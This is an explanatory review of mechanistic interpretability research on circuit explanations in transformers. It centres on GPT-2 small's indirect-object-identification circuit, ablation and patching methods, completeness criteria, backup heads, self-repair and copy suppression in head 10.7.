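# Limits of circuit explanations of transformers: missing attention heads, alternative circuits and tests of a proposed mechanism

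## What a circuit explanation claims and how it is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. Much of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. A common result is a circuit explanation, which is the claim that a small set of a transformer's parts produces a particular behaviour, with an account of what each part does. Researchers have published such explanations for how models compare numbers, complete the documentation of Python functions and choose the right name to end a sentence.

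The standard example is the name-choosing task, in which "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose it in *Interpretability in the Wild* because it makes linguistic sense and a short procedure solves it: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does the task, and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads.

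### From tokens to a choice of name

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

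For IOI, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and it is positive when the model gives Mary the higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels whatever raises both names equally, such as the parts of the model that predict that some name comes next. The measure also suits the architecture because the residual stream is a sum and logits are close to a linear function of it, so each part of the model adds roughly its own amount to the difference.

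The parts that do most of the work in the IOI explanation are attention heads. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all, and "head 10.7" means head 7 in layer 10. A head moves information from one token position to another. (The other main kind of part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately.) If x_i is the residual stream at position i, the head first gives every position j up to i a weight:

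A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j)

It then adds to position i the weighted sum:

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The first formula is the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. Position i supplies a query, each position j supplies a key, and position j gets a large weight if its key matches the query well. The second is the output-value part, which determines what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. For example, a head at the final "to" might have a query-key part that picks out Mary and an output-value part that copies whatever name the head attends to. If its attention were redirected to John, it would promote John just as strongly. A plot of where a head attends therefore shows only half of what the head does. An earlier head can influence a later one by changing its queries, keys or values.

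### Three claims in one explanation

A model's computation forms a graph. The nodes are the model's components, such as attention heads, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph. Some researchers specify it as a list of nodes and others as a list of edges. A list of edges is more specific, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. Researchers can test individual edges because the residual stream is a sum, so they can change one component's contribution to the input of one later component without changing that contribution for any other.

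To explain a behaviour with a subgraph is to claim that the subgraph's parts matter to that behaviour, that they have the roles assigned to them, and that nothing else matters. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

Researchers usually test whether a part matters by disabling it and measuring how far the logit difference falls. This test can overstate or understate the part's importance. Disabling a head may push the network into a state that never arises in normal use, so that performance drops for reasons unrelated to names. The test may also miss a head that matters, because a later part makes up for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites one measurement in which such self-repair restored about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% was visible to the experimenter.

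A head's role is harder to establish. In the example sentence, Mary is the first name, the only name that occurs once, and the indirect object. A head that attends to Mary and raises the logit for that name fits all three descriptions. If it still does so when the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", the first description is ruled out. But testing more sentences about shops and drinks can't show whether the same head does something unrelated in computer code.

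Researchers often imply that nothing outside the circuit matters, without saying so directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a 2026 position paper, lists this among the assumptions behind this kind of experiment. It also lists the assumptions that the intervention does not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, this establishes an effect of that particular ablation, but "not yet a unique localisation".

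### Removing a signal and restoring it

Ablation replaces a part's output with something that carries no information about the task. Zero ablation substitutes zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. A head may write some constant amount on every input, and later layers may depend on that constant, which zero ablation removes along with everything else the head writes. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share.

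The choice of reference prompts determines which information averaging removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and Anna gives someone the drink. Averaging over the IOI sentences would have removed information about which name is repeated, but not the information that a name is repeated, which is true of every IOI sentence and which the proposed mechanism uses. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

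Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. The replacement is at least a value the head really produces, though it may introduce information from that prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice among these methods can change a circuit's score considerably.

Activation patching is the more general technique of copying an activation from one run into another. In its restoring form it goes like this:

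1. Run the model on a clean prompt, here the original sentence, and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved clean value.
4. Measure how far the logit difference moves back towards its clean value.

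Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the last step as a fraction:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Here LD is the logit difference, always Mary minus John. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean behaviour. Scores in between can be ambiguous. If the clean difference is 3.5, the corrupted one −3.5 and the patched one 0, the score is 0.5. The patch may have partly restored the clean behaviour, or it may have damaged the model so badly that every logit is equal. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well, although they trust the logit difference more than any other single metric.

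Patching detects only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above contain a repeated name, so a head that signals only that some name occurs twice would produce nearly the same output on both, and patching it would change little. Patching would detect this head if the corrupted prompt had three different names.

Researchers can also run the same procedure in reverse. They start from the clean prompt, overwrite one head's output with its corrupted output, and check whether the behaviour breaks. Restoring a clean output tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while overwriting it tests whether the behaviour needs it.

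Restoring a head's clean output and destroying it can lead to different conclusions about whether the head matters. If the behaviour requires heads A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, while destroying either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but destroying A alone has no visible effect, because B still works. An experimenter who only destroys signals, one head at a time, would then conclude that neither head matters. Restoring can also mislead, because a late head's clean output already reflects the computation in every clean layer before it. Restoring that one head can bring back the whole behaviour and leave the earlier parts of the circuit undiscovered.

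Applied to a whole circuit, the two directions give four tests, which Miller and colleagues set out as follows.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

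Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part at once. It cannot tell whether the head acts on the logits directly or by way of some other head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the IOI study, separates the two. To test the direct influence of a sender on a receiver:

1. Record all activations on the original prompt and on a new one with three different names.
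2. Go back to the original prompt, give the sender its output from the new prompt, and freeze every other head at its original output.
3. Run the model forward in this state, letting the MLPs recompute.
4. Save the input that the receiver would now get. With the other heads frozen, any change in it came from the sender without passing through another head.
5. Run the original prompt once more with that saved input in place at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in logit difference.

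These experiments mostly change one part at a time, which leaves a gap that Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) describe in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Summarise the outputs of two connected heads by single numbers a and b, and suppose b follows a along a straight line, b = ma + c. Patching the first head moves the pair along that line. Patching the second leaves a at its ordinary value a₀ and moves only b. No single patch reaches any other point. Now take any theory of the mechanism and add to it a multiple of

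(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The new term is zero in all the experiments, so both theories fit the data perfectly. But their predictions for when both heads change can differ by any amount.

Real connections are not exactly linear, and in the 185 recorded runs that Kadu and colleagues analysed, single patches gave some evidence about such interactions, though it was weak. They also measured the interaction directly for one connection in the IOI circuit. With the later head's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. The usual shortcut therefore does little harm on that connection, though they call the result exploratory.

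### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three numerical criteria for a finished circuit, and later work uses versions of them. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference over IOI sentences when C runs normally and the experimenter mean-ablates everything outside it. The backslash means "without".

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
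- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C there is some set K of other parts of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model when run alone. It is complete if it still performs like the model after the same parts are disabled in both. It is minimal if each of its parts affects performance in at least some condition.

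Wang and colleagues use a toy case to show why the second criterion is needed. A model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which share no parts. Their outputs are joined by an OR, so the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them runs and 0 if neither does. A researcher finds C₁ and tests it. F(M) and F(C₁) are both 3, so C₁ gets a perfect score for faithfulness. The researcher then takes K to be all of C₁. The circuit without K is empty and scores 0, but the model without K still contains C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is the difference between the two, 3, which is the worst possible in this case.

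A second researcher could find C₂ and report the same perfect faithfulness. The two circuits would have no parts in common, but readers could not detect the conflict from either faithfulness score. In the table of four tests, C₁ passes both tests of whether the circuit is enough to do the task and fails both tests of whether the model needs it.

The toy case also explains why the minimality criterion tests each part of a circuit after removing a set K of other parts. The correct circuit here contains both C₁ and C₂, but removing any one part of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ takes over. Removing that part has an effect only if C₂ is removed first, so the test needs K = C₂.

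Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most automated methods of finding circuits disrupt signals and keep the parts whose loss harms performance, which recovers at best some branches of an OR. They also show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains exactly one branch of each OR, so rewarding circuits for being both small and faithful favours incomplete ones.

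Completeness is expensive to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers sample them, or settle for a single test that removes the whole circuit and asks whether performance collapses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the single test in this form, where m is the performance metric and ∅ stands for the model with everything ablated:

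faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M \ C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. In the toy case, C₁ scores 1 on both, which reveals the error.

Removing the circuit and checking whether performance collapses does not reveal every missing head. Suppose the behaviour needs a head b together with either of two interchangeable heads, a₁ or a₂, and the proposed circuit is a₁ and b. This circuit is faithful. Removing it leaves a₂ without b, so performance collapses and the circuit gets a perfect completeness score despite omitting a₂. The original criterion detects the omission when K = {a₁}, because removing a₁ breaks the circuit but not the full model, which can still use a₂.

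A circuit can also score higher than the model it is supposed to explain, because some heads make the right answer less likely and the circuit may leave them out. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 79 heads that keeps about 60% of the intact model's margin and a larger set of 189 that does better than the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem, because a researcher can find half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones and still get apparently full performance.

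### Matching a network to an algorithm

None of the three criteria tests the claim about roles, since a circuit can satisfy them all even if the description of what its heads do is wrong. Causal abstraction formally defines when such a description is correct: if an algorithm describes a network, then intervening on a variable in the algorithm and on the matching activations in the network must give the same output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test it, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at that location, which should encode 9. One then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with those activations swapped in. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 9 + 3 = 12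 instead of the usual 6. A full test repeats this for every pair of inputs and every variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the theory and treats ablation, activation patching and path patching as special cases. The definition leaves open how one may translate between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translations can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. On the IOI task, the paper's translations reached 100% agreement even in untrained language models with random weights.

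## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and the heads it missed

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit for the IOI task backwards from the logits. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. At each stage they looked at where the newly found heads attend and ran an experiment on what those heads write. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

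| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads' record |
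| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name mover heads are missing |

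### From the output back to the repeated name

The first round of path patching identified five heads with notable direct effects on the logit difference. Corrupting the direct contribution of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits sharply reduced the difference, while corrupting that of 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers. They attend from the final "to" to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. The more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

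To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix as if the head attended only to that position, converted the result to logits, and measured how often the name was among the top five. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%. With the sign of the matrix reversed, the two negative heads score 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so they suppress the name they attend to about as reliably as the name movers promote it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this suppression makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong.

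An earlier part of the model must direct the name movers' attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name. These heads attend mostly to the second "John". When the researchers corrupted the heads' input to the name movers, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

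The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the position information took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the name information left it at 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16, almost as strong a preference for "John" as the original preference for "Mary". A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

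logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if the information is original and −1 if reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The position information comes from two groups of heads in earlier layers. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend to the token just after the first. Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of B after "A B ... A", but here their output indicates an earlier position. When Wang and colleagues patched both groups with activations from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the fall they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching with activations from sentences that had different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that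 fall.

### Eight heads that came to light after an ablation

Since most classes contain several heads that do similar work, Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some. When they simultaneously ablated all three name movers, the heads with the largest positive effect on the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated. Other heads that had contributed little before now raised the logit of "Mary". The negative heads lowered it less than before, and 10.7 even raised it slightly. Of the heads that now helped, eight belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. They called these eight backup name mover heads.

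Only four of the eight backup name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

Wang and colleagues' discovery of the name movers depended on the order of their experiments. They first used path patching to the logits, which freezes all other heads, so the backup heads could not compensate. If they had begun by ablating the name movers as a group, the 5% drop in logit difference would have suggested that these heads hardly matter.

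### What the scores left open

The 26-head circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's performance, coming within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Every head also passes the minimality test, though some barely pass, with an effect of 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit appeared complete in two tests but not in a third. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared their logit differences. These stayed close when the heads removed were random subsets of the circuit or whole classes. The third test used a greedy search, which chose heads one at a time to widen the gap between the circuit and the model. It found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of them had in common.

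The ten random subsets were also a small sample. Chen and colleagues later scored circuits from an automated search in this way. With ten subsets, they got a score of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.2. With thirty, the score was 1.2 and the standard deviation was still 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness alone would have favored it over the proposed circuit, even though it lacked half the heads. Removing heads at random or by class showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because the full model kept working after removals that broke the circuit. The two circuits did about equally badly when greedy search chose the removals, so the 13 extra heads helped only on the easier tests.

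Several parts of the mechanism also remained unexplained:

- Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs. Ablating any one of them except the first left the model able to do the task, but ablating all the later ones together made it fail.
- They did not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what part the layer norms play (the steps that rescale the residual stream before a component reads it).
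- They did not work out how the induction heads come to act as pointers, and for lack of time they skipped some checks on the weights of the duplicate token heads.
- They could only guess why backup heads exist. Their guess was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards networks that can do without any one part.

### Why single ablations miss redundant causes

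*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that the problem with backup heads is an old one in the philosophy of causation. Ablation relies on a counterfactual theory, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Two interchangeable heads in a network can overdetermine its output in the same way, and a search that ablates one head at a time discards both.

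If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Mueller classes backup heads as a case of this, which is called preemption. The name movers copy the name to the output and in doing so suppress the backup heads' effect, which appears only when the name movers are removed.

Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the known parts and see what appears. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, and testing every combination of parts is infeasible in all but small networks. The practical importance of this problem is unclear. Mueller concedes that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each makes a measurable contribution.

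Mueller argues that missing even a few parts can matter because the misses may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search that ablates one component at a time will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

### Self-repair in other models

Backup behaviour also occurs in a larger model and on a different task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when one ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller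 than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output.

The later layers were compensating for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the predicted word, also lowered it less when the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the word. In the middle layers, where the effects are strongest, the changes in attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

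DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text like the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

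By this measure, many heads in later layers undergo self-repair, but the repair is partial. Its size varies greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head, and on some words the model does better with the head ablated.

Part of it turned out to be arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything still in the stream counts for more:

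Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Suppose a word has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component compensates. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for roughly 30% of the repair, but they treat the figure as a rough indication because such ratios are unstable.

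Another part of the repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons produce much of this effect on any given prompt, but they differ between prompts. For the head that Rushing and Nanda examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the words. Attention heads can have the same effect through copy suppression, which lowers the logit of a word that earlier components already predict.

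Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for circuit research. A researcher looking for a circuit only needs to know whether a head matters, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their importance is greatly underestimated. But self-repair can determine whether a head near the cutoff is included in the circuit.

### Reserves or counterweights

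Rushing and Nanda found reasons to doubt that the backup name movers stay idle until another part fails, as the word "backup" suggests. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names with nothing ablated. They also do so when given the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read.

This fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer improves the current guess at the next word. On this account, the first head able to do a job does it and writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. Rushing and Nanda offer this as speculation and report, as evidence against it, that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

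Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a more precise proposal in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the parts that seem to compensate for an ablated part already respond to it in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were responding to. They tested this by gradually turning down a signal in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the judgement. The researchers set these neurons' values with a dose λ, where λ = 1 gives the normal value, λ = −1 gives the value for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 gives the midpoint.

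A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat as λ falls and then rise at some threshold. What they found was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In one model, a counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they lowered the dose beyond full reversal. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to followed such a line with a negative slope.

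On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation each apply a dose that the experimenter does not choose and that varies from prompt to prompt. The account also removes the need to explain why a model would keep backup components for damage that never occurs. But the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, with components selected because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The doses used to check the line lay between those used to fit it, so the result counts against a sharp threshold but does not rule out a gentle curve. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling. This does not contradict the 30% reported by Rushing and Nanda, who removed whole heads on ordinary text, but it suggests that the mix of causes depends on the intervention.

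### Searching for what the first search missed

Whatever the backups are doing in the intact model, their importance grows when the name movers go. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a search method. Given a set S of heads already known to matter, they score every other head u as follows:

score(u) = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

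The effect is the change in the model's whole output distribution, so the method does not require the right answer. Subtracting the second term avoids counting a head as a backup when it is equally important in both conditions.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit with S set to the three name movers. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they set S to other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The method's ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on the model being damaged.

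Gong and colleagues' measurements also bear on the dispute over whether the backup heads are idle until name movers are removed. The eight backups together added 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation and 1.68 after it. They were already active, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers. The model still depends on this increase, since holding the backups at their original outputs after the ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

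Adding the eight top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 of the circuit with the documented backups. This score only measures incompleteness when the name movers are removed, so a greedy search like the one that found the gap of 3.09 might still find a large gap in the larger circuit. Results elsewhere are weaker. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on other sets of heads and other prompts, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, the chosen heads always completed a circuit better than random heads did, but on three of them the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well.

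This method needs a known set of heads to remove. Chen and colleagues try to find redundant connections without such a set. They distinguish three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share. Corrupting inputs one at a time finds the AND and ADDER edges, and restoring them one at a time finds the OR and ADDER edges. Running both searches therefore finds all three kinds and tells them apart, with at most twice the computation of one search.

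In one example from GPT-2 small, an OR gate had an effect of 0.28 with both edges in place, 0.27 with either one removed and 0 with both removed. Removing one edge at a time lowers the effect by just 0.01, so a search that uses single ablations would discard the edge. When Chen and colleagues matched the edges to the IOI head classes, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from a single class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the inputs to an AND gate tended to come from different classes.

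The completeness test was to delete the whole circuit and measure the accuracy that remained, so lower accuracy is better. The results below are for IOI, with circuits of 1,000 edges.

| Search method | Corrupting only | Restoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (tests edges one by one) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP (estimates effects from gradients) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning (learns which edges to keep) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

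Most of the gain comes from the restoring search, but on its own that search yields less faithful circuits because it misses AND edges. Even with both searches, the rest of the model gets a quarter to a third of the answers right. The method also has trouble with preemption, because restoring a head's clean output brings back only what the head was doing in the intact model, which is nothing if the head was a completely idle backup. The IOI backups do appear in these circuits, presumably because they were never completely idle.

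Some behaviours may have no substantial backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things, in four models. It then deletes each circuit, repeats the search on the rest of the model, and finds no compact replacement with more than negligible faithfulness. The paper notes that a backup might be spread over many more edges or show up only on other data. The test would also miss a backup that shares edges with the main circuit. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers depend on the same S-inhibition heads as the name movers, so deleting the whole IOI circuit, including those heads, would disable the backups too.

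## Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small: one head explained across ordinary text

On IOI prompts, head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which attend to "Mary" and lower that name's logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model "hedge", but they had seen the head only on sentences from 15 templates in which one person gives another an object. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Copy Suppression*, 2023) studied it on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and found that it lowers the logits of many kinds of word. Lowering "Mary" is one instance of this more general behaviour.

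### Lowering a word that the model is about to repeat

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". GPT-2 small's earlier layers instead favour "love", which is already in the sentence. McDougall and colleagues describe what happens next in three steps:

1. Earlier layers write a prediction of "love" into the residual stream at "and".
2. Head 10.7, reading the stream at "and", attends back to the earlier "love".
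3. The head writes against the direction that raises the logit of "love". That logit falls, and "war" becomes more probable.

This behavior is called copy suppression. On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The same mechanism lowers wrong copied words in other text, but here the copied word is correct.

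The same account covers a third description of such heads. Earlier researchers had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the logit of B after "A B ... A" in random repeated sequences. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on anti-induction and on suppression in IOI. Heads that did one tended to do the other, and 10.7 scored highest in GPT-2 small on both. A researcher with only one of these datasets could easily have concluded that the head relied on details of that task.

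To see how common copy suppression is in ordinary text, they looked at the 5% of tokens where removing the head's effect did the most harm to the model's predictions. These tokens account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample of them, three conditions held:

- One of the ten tokens that the model favoured just before the head was already in the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
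- It was also among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In one case the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the head made a second "Adobe" less likely and "passwords" more likely. However, the sample contains only places where the head helps a lot. Across all the text, the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better.

### Evidence from the weights

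McDougall and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the head's weights, which do not depend on a choice of prompts. Let W_U be the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, with one row for each token. Let E hold a vector for each token as it stands after the first MLP, with one column for each token. The head's two halves then give two square tables:

output table = W_U W_O W_V E

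attention table = W_U W_Qᵀ W_K E

Each table has a row and a column for every one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The "love" column of the output table lists what the head adds to each logit when it attends only to "love". If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entry, which is the one for "love" itself, should be among the lowest in that column. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is one of the ten lowest in its column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token's logit was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases.

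The "love" row of the attention table shows how strongly the head attends to each possible earlier token when the model predicts "love". For 95.72% of tokens, the largest entry in the row is the diagonal one, which pairs the token with itself.

This second result could have a simpler explanation. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits, so the vector for predicting "love" resembles the vector for reading it. The head might just be matching similar vectors, as a duplicate token head does when it attends from the second "John" to the first. If so, the match should be at least as good when the query contains the vector for a token that is present as when it contains the vector for a token the model predicts.

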